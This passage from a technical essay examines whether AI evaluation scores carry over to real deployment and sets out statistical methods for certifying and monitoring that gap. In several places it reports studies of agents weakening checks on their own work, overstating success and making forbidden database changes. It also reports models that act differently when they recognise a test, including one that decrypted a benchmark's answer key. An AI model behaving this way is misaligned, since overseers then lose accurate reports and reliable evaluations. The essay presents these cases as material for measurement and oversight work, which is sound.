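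Rerunning a model on its own traffic does reveal such differences, although it requires grades for both sets of replies. It can also show whether a better simulation helps. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second language model to imitate the tools. A third model then tried to pick the real continuation from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, this judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance. Misbehaviour rates in the simulation were then close to those in the real sessions.

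### Differences between graders and between deployments

Deployment simulation applies the same graders before and after release. Many companies cannot do this with a capability test, because the test has an answer key and real use has none. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared two graders on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations in which an AI agent could change records in a database. One grader compared the final database with a correct version, as benchmarks do. The other was a language model that read the transcript, a method companies often use for live services. The two graders agreed on only 56.2% of the conversations.

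The difference between two graders' average scores can't exceed the share of episodes on which they disagree, so in this case the benchmark score and the judge's score could differ by up to 43.8 points on the same episodes. An owner who used one grader for the test and the other for deployment might mistake that difference for a transfer gap, or miss a real gap that it cancelled out.

In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read. A simple rule that compared expected and actual database changes caught all 11. Repeating the judgment would not have exposed these errors, since the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

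Deployment scores can differ between groups of users even when the grader is the same. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used the same language-model judges on about 8,600 real coding sessions from two collections. In the public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its own work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. The rates were 0.0% and 0.1% in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The collections differ in models, users and tasks, so the comparison does not identify a cause, but a single published rate would have been badly wrong for one of the two groups.

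Rates also vary over time for a single model. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this variation. A claim that a score transfers therefore needs to specify a date as well as a group of users.

### Old prompts that still gave useful forecasts

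The environment caused large errors without any change in prompts. The reverse also happened when Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Seegmiller and Preum split by time, user group and place. By then the prompts were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns and that 3% contained only a greeting.

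A diagnostic fitted to these conversations might well flag a large share of 2026 traffic. Yet forecasts from them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. Closer prompts gave better forecasts, but the old ones still had some use despite two or three years of visible change.

Some of this success is easy to achieve. Fabricated facts are far more common than extremism in every recent model, so even a crude method will put the categories in roughly the right order. Predicting differences between models is harder. The old prompts predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five models within each category, the average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1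 at a rate similar to that in production, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

An error factor of 2.44 would be large for a capability score. If it applied to the contract model's 10% failure rate, the true rate could be from about 4% to 24%, and the deployment score from 76% to 96%. Even a factor of 1.75 would give a score range of about 82% to 94%. A developer can use forecasts this rough to decide which behaviours to investigate, but not to determine whether a score is within 3 points.

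Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors, putting the difference at about 37 times, for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly covers. That figure can't be an ordinary average of the same errors, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. It is plausible that errors are larger for these behaviours, but WildChat's gaps may not fully explain why, since the simulation also forecast two of the six, calculator hacking and fabricated facts, badly from recent traffic.

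### Simulated customers at a bank

The clearest evidence on task performance comes from Nubank, a bank with customers in Brazil. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested the bank's customer-service agents in simulated conversations, with a language model playing the customer and software imitating the bank's systems. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries.

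The simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than a set of off-topic conversations was, measured by the cosine distance between the groups' average embeddings. In the best case, the distance between simulated and real conversations was 0.035. In a separate comparison of scores, agent versions that scored better in simulation also tended to score better in production.

Neither result is strong evidence about the level of a score. Two groups can have the same average embedding but very different spreads, a problem that Saghir's hate-speech experiment showed for Mahalanobis distance. With only four versions, the orders would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

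Live experiments give better support for using the simulation to choose between agents. Alcobaça and colleagues used it to develop a replacement agent, then randomly assigned customers to the old or new agent. The new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points. A later change of language model, also chosen through simulation, raised it by another 8.8 points. Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation only to select candidates for live tests, and write that it does not need to reproduce production scores exactly.

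### How far apart tests and traffic are

Traditional evaluations look much less like real traffic than any of these simulations. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as production traffic or an evaluation. The evaluations included maths problems, coding tasks and tests for deceptive behaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every evaluation group as evaluations, but only 5.38% of production transcripts. Many of those mislabelled production transcripts came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

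These figures put a lower limit on the total variation distance between tests and traffic. It is at least the difference between the shares that the detector labels as evaluations:

0.989 − 0.0538 ≈ 0.935.

The detector read whole transcripts, including the model's replies, while the bound on the transfer gap concerns inputs. But if the same model and software produced both sets of transcripts, the two input distributions must differ at least as much as the transcript distributions do, because passing two distributions through the same random process cannot make them easier to distinguish.

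Under covariate shift, the gap is at most the total variation distance, so the tightest limit this bound could give here is 93 points in either direction. That rules out nothing for a model that scores 90% on its test, because its score can't fall by more than 90 points or rise by more than 10 anyway.

Using the detector as a cutoff does not help either. An analyst who flags every production transcript that the detector does not label as an evaluation would flag 94.6% of production transcripts. If the model succeeds on 90% of the rest, its deployment score is between 5% and 99%, depending on how often it succeeds on the flagged ones.

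For rare behaviours, a useful bound would require an extremely small total variation distance. To exclude an increase from 1.7 to 35.2 per 100,000, the distance would have to be below 0.00034.

None of this is evidence that scores fail to transfer. The detector's written reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Suppose every prompt in the contract test begins with a question number, and no customer's prompt does. The total variation distance between the two sets of prompts is then 1, the largest possible, but the transfer gap is zero if the model ignores the question numbers and everything else is the same.

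A detector's failure to distinguish simulated from real conversations proves just as little. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic. The difference between the two shares gives a lower limit of about 0.003 on the distance between the simulated and real sets, but no upper limit, since another detector might separate them much better.

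### When models do worse on the test

Format could still affect a score if a model recognises that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. In the alignment evaluations that Williams and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares safety evaluations with production decisions that test a similar distinction, for agents on long tasks that contain a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in production, so the transfer gap was negative. This is the opposite of the natural worry that models behave well when they think someone is testing them and worse afterwards.

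The models did better in production than in these evaluations, so an analyst who took a large distance between the two as proof that the models do worse in use would have been wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the production situations were similar to the evaluations but not identical, so some may have been easier.

Hsu and Arnesen's experiment on the evaluations gives stronger evidence about a cause. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure substantially raised its success rate when the stated objective was correct and substantially lowered it when the objective was wrong. The models with the largest gaps most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary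 work.

A small experiment on newer models had a different result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice describes the post's findings as very tentative, and this one comes from a single task. The result may not contradict the OpenAI experiment, because the added sentence mentions behaviour and so hints at the objective.

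Both experiments expose a weakness in input diagnostics. One sentence in a long prompt may hardly change the prompt's leverage, yet it can change a model's success rate by many points. Removing a question number or another harmless sign that the prompt is a test might change the leverage more without affecting the success rate.

A high rate of evaluation awareness also does not show the direction of the gap between evaluation and deployment. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is in use.

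In other cases, test results looked better than behaviour in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents that its earlier evaluations had missed, involving a model built for long-running tasks. The company paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. Improvements on these led to safer behaviour in production, which is evidence that results transfer better when a test reflects the kinds and lengths of tasks the model is used for.

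Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers. A customer's similar question would have no encrypted answer key, so these successes are no evidence of how well the model would answer it.

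## What labelled deployment samples can certify

If the contract company has lawyers grade a random sample of the answers its customers received, those grades measure the deployment score directly. The company no longer has to assume anything about how success varies with length, language or distance from the test.

Suppose the company has expanded its test to 2,000 questions, and the model answers 1,800 correctly. Lawyers then grade the model's answers to 800 randomly chosen customer prompts and find 640 correct. The scores are 90% and 80%, but some of the 10-point difference could be due to chance.

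### A certificate from 800 grades

Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck can explain. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too high by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to averages that are too low. Setting this chance equal to δ gives

ε = √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)].

The owner accepts a 5% chance of error and allows 2.5% for each score, so ln(1/δ) is 3.69.

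- The evaluation score is at least 0.900 − √(3.69/4,000) = 0.870.
- The deployment score is at most 0.800 + √(3.69/1,600) = 0.848.

The probability that both limits hold is at least 95%, so the owner can certify a gap of at least 2 points. The certificate is valid under covariate shift, conditional shift or both. It would therefore cover a loss caused by an app that cuts off long contracts, even though no calculation on the prompts can detect that loss.

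A lower bound of two points on the gap is less than the owner's 3-point margin, but the same grades support a stronger bound. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for the most variable case, a success rate of 50%. Exact binomial limits are 0.886 for the benchmark and 0.827 for deployment, so the gap is at least about 5.9 points. Both calculations treat the 2,000 benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population. If the owner only wants to compare deployment with the advertised 90%, she knows that figure exactly and can use the whole 5% error allowance for the deployment score. Even Hoeffding's inequality then gives a gap of at least 5.7 points.

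Grading sampled deployment answers can also certify that a score transfers. If 360 of 400 sampled answers were correct, the exact 95% lower limit on the deployment score would be just above 87%, within 3 points of the advertised score.

The assumptions now concern how the company collects and grades its data, which it can control. Every prompt from the period must have an equal chance of selection, so the company can't use a sample of complaints. The results must also be independent. If the company took ten prompts from each of 80 customers, and results for the same customer had a correlation of 0.2, the 800 grades would give only as much information as about 800/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 286, independent grades. The upper limit on the deployment score would rise to about 0.88, and the Hoeffding bound would no longer give a certificate. The lawyers must also apply the same standard to test answers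 and customers' answers. A simple safeguard is to mix the two in one batch and hide where each answer came from.

### Watching a model over time

A certificate covers only the period that the sample came from. If the owner tested a fresh sample every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a test that an analyst can check after every new grade.

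1. Compute an upper limit on the error rate in the evaluation, with a chance of at most δ_S that it is too low.
2. After each graded deployment answer, compute a lower limit on the average deployment error so far. The chance that this limit is ever too high, at any time, must be at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance, such as 3 points.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the limits is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This guarantee holds even if the deployment distribution keeps changing, provided the results are independent and the loss is bounded.

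The limit that holds at all times is difficult to construct. An analyst could divide the 5% among the checks, giving check number i a share of 6/(π²i²), but the twelfth check would then get only 0.02%. This division ignores the data that successive checks share. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that exploit the overlap, and in their simulation these were tighter at every sample size.

Their image experiments show why a monitor should track errors rather than how unfamiliar the inputs look. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on blurred, shifted and scribbled-over ones, with an alarm set to go off if the error rate rose by 10 points. Shifting the digits was the only change that was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. When they added fog to photographs at three levels, only the heaviest consistently triggered the alarm.

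The test can react slowly because it tracks an average. If the error rate is 10% for six months and then jumps to 20%, the average after two more months is only 12.5%. An analyst can start a new test at every step and act on the first alarm, but this weakens the guarantee. With δ at 5%, false alarms come at least 20 steps apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of one such scheme falls as the harm grows.

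*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* illustrates the delay for a language model. In the question-answering experiment mentioned earlier, harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raised an alarm at about step 530. The study's own monitor, which also uses machine-labelled inputs, raised one at about step 500. The experiments' default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so both methods would take longer at 5%. In the study's image experiment, a monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm, although the error had passed the permitted level.

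### Reweighting the grades the company already has

Importance weighting is cheaper because it reuses the evaluation's grades. In the earlier example with 800 short and 200 long contracts, customers sent 70% long ones, so each long contract got a weight of 3.5 and each short one 0.375. A common measure of what this costs is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/2,562.5 ≈ 390.

The 1,000 grades are worth about 390, because most of the weighted score comes from only 200 contracts.

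Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to set the margin of error around individual predictions. Suppose a score predictor is off by more than 10 marks for 4% of short contracts and 34% of long ones. On the test, 10% of its errors are that large, so "within 10 marks" is a valid 90% statement, but on customers' contracts the share is 25%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for this by weighting each test item's error by q(x)/p(x) before choosing the margin. If covariate shift holds and the weights are correct, the wider margin again covers at least 90% of new scores. The guarantee applies to individual predictions, so it does not bound the transfer gap.

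Weighting again reduces the effective sample size. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that it also makes the actual coverage more variable. But worst-case calculations can overstate the loss. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weights are about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds based on the largest weight divide the size of the graded set by 21, although the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth.

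In practice, analysts have to estimate the weights, but *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights sometimes give less variable results than the true ones. In the contract example, weights based on the actual number of long contracts in the test correct for having drawn slightly too many or too few.

Weighting cannot replace missing items. The coverage theorem, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states it, requires calibration data wherever deployment inputs occur. In the earlier example with traffic of 30% short contracts, 40% long contracts and 30% spreadsheets, the test has no spreadsheets. Short contracts get a weight of 0.375 and long ones a weight of 2. The effective sample size is now 537, higher than before, even though the test omits 30% of the traffic. The only sign of the gap is that the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, and software that rescales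 them to average 1 removes that sign.

Landesberg and Narayan had a similar problem when they reweighted one language model's logged responses to estimate the quality of other models' responses. For the models that differed from the original, stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%. Yet the estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about as well as guessing. This was partly because only 19 to 49% of the logged responses were typical of those other models, and partly because the models' APIs gave unreliable probabilities.

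### Auditing a cheap grader

Causal Judge Evaluation uses expensive grades for some answers and a cheap grader for the rest. An analyst fits a curve f that converts the cheap grader's score S into an expected expensive grade Y. For each new model, customer group or period, the analyst then collects a small sample of expensive grades and tests whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. If it is, the converted scores have the right average for that model, group or period, even if they are wrong about individual answers.

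The method also withholds a score if more than 5% of the cheap scores fall outside the range seen in the calibration data and the curve is flat at its ends. The range check is a one-dimensional hull test. Even when the score is withheld, rankings between models may still be usable.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts and five model configurations, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The calibration carried over to three of the four new configurations but overestimated the quality of the unhelpful one by 31 points on a 100-point scale. With expensive grades for 5% of the responses, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at one-fourteenth of the cost of grading everything. It averaged 94% over all settings. Nominal 95% intervals from the raw cheap scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for calibration error contained it about 95% of the time.

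The expensive grader was GPT-5, so these figures measure agreement with a stronger model, not with people. The benchmark also did not test a change in customers' questions, because all five configurations answered the same prompts.

A separate experiment suggests that such a change could matter. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of winning answers in the calibration data while the share in the test data stayed near 51%. With 30% winners in calibration, the estimate was 14 points too low, and with 70% it was 14 points too high. The contract owner could face the same problem if she calibrates a grader on a test where 90% of answers are right. Her estimate of the deployment score would tend to be too close to 90%, so she would miss part of the gap she is looking for.

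The audit can catch this if it is large enough. Landesberg and Narayan recommend roughly 50 to 200 expensive grades per setting. If Y − f(S) has a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 grades give an interval of about ±4 points. The audit could then pass even if the bias were larger than the owner's margin, so she should report the interval rather than the pass.

### Where leverage helps

Leverage can help decide which answers to grade. The company fixes a cutoff, ideally one calibrated on held-out items, and splits all its customers' prompts into a flagged and an unflagged group. Lawyers grade a random sample from each. If q is the flagged share of traffic, and s_f and s_u are the success rates in the two samples, then

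deployment score ≈ q s_f + (1 − q) s_u.

This estimate is unbiased even if leverage has nothing to do with errors, because the company knows q exactly and samples at random within each group. With n_f and n_u grades, its variance is

q² s_f(1 − s_f)/n_f + (1 − q)² s_u(1 − s_u)/n_u.

The most efficient split, called Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample size proportional to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. For a diagnostic that flags 10% of prompts, the table gives the number of grades needed to match the precision of grading 800 prompts drawn at random from all traffic.

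| Success: flagged, unflagged | In proportion to traffic | Best split | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 800 | 800 | 1,312 |
| 60%, 92% | 726 | 691 | 998 |
| 5%, 98% | 179 | 174 | 261 |

Flags greatly reduce the number of grades needed only if they almost separate right answers from wrong ones, and none of the evidence on leverage shows separation close to that. With proportional sampling, a difference like the one in the middle row would reduce the number of grades needed by about 9%. Taking half the sample from the flagged group makes the overall score less precise in the first two rows, but it measures the flagged group more precisely. If that group's success rate is 60%, 400 grades give a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 points for the 80 grades the group would get in a proportional sample of 800.

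Predicted success is usually a better basis for the groups. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many datasets and found that grouping images by predicted success was generally more efficient than grouping them by embeddings. The gains over simple random sampling ranged from none to about tenfold, and they warn that gains may shrink on unfamiliar data, where the predictions are poorer. The contract company could therefore group prompts by its score predictor's output and use leverage to set aside prompts for which the prediction is mostly extrapolation.

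Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested similar designs on human grades of language-model answers. On preference data, forming ten groups by automatic score and sampling from each in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error by 7 to 38%. Shuffling the scores removed the gain. Setting quotas by the automatic grader's confidence instead was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on the error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut one group's quota from 25 grades to 5 because the grader was almost certain about those answers, but people accepted only 77% of them.

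Setting quotas based on early grades can also invalidate a certificate. In the same study, ordinary 95% intervals computed after setting quotas this way contained the true score only 75 to 91% of the time. An owner who needs a stated error rate should therefore fix the quotas beforehand or use a method designed for adaptive sampling. She also needs limits that account for variance, because with proportional sampling, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin with or without groups.

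Leverage saves far more grading if the owner relies on the evaluation for the unflagged prompts. Suppose reweighted test results put the success rate on unflagged prompts at 92%. Without any grades for the flagged 10%, the deployment score lies between 82.8% and 92.8%. If lawyers grade 100 flagged answers and find 60 correct, Hoeffding's inequality narrows this to between 87.4% and 90.2%, ignoring sampling error in the 92%. The narrower range again assumes covariate shift among the unflagged prompts, and the owner needs some grades from that group to check this assumption.

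### When grading is costly, private or unreliable

Lawyers would need 133 hours to grade 800 legal answers at ten minutes each. Prediction-powered inference reduces the number they must grade by grading every answer automatically and using the lawyers' grades to estimate the automatic grader's average error. Suppose the automatic grader passes 88% of all answers given to customers. In a random sample of 400, 8% of answers pass the automatic grader but fail the lawyers' review, and 2% do the reverse. The automatic pass rate is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected score is 82%. Its standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 from the lawyers' grades alone, which is equivalent to about 50% more lawyers' grades.

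In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) add sampling by groups to prediction-powered inference and derive intervals that are valid without assumptions about the automatic grader's quality. However, the savings from sampling by groups overlap with those from the statistical correction. After Liu and colleagues sampled from ten score groups, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5%.

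Confidentiality is harder to work around. If only consenting customers' answers are available, the certificate covers only those customers. The company can instead sample from all traffic and count as correct every answer it isn't allowed to read, which makes failure hardest to prove. Suppose it can't read 80 of the 800 sampled answers, and 576 of the other 720 are correct. Counting the 80 as correct gives 656 out of 800, or 82%, and the exact binomial limits still certify a gap of about 4 points. If many more customers refused consent, the limits would no longer certify a gap.

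Grading errors shrink the measured gap between evaluation and deployment scores but cannot create one, provided the error rates are the same on both sides. If lawyers reject a fraction a of correct answers and accept a fraction b of wrong ones, a true score s is measured as (1 − a)s + b(1 − s), so the measured gap is (1 − a − b) times the true one. With a at 5% and b at 10%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5. A certificate of failure therefore remains valid despite these errors, but a certificate that the score transfers may not.

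Grading errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the two sets. If lawyers wrongly reject correct answers at a rate 3 percentage points higher for customers' long contracts than for the short ones in the test, the measured gap can be almost 3 points even when the model is equally accurate on both. Having a second lawyer regrade a random part of each set would let the owner estimate the gap these errors produce and subtract it from the measured gap before comparing the result with her margin.
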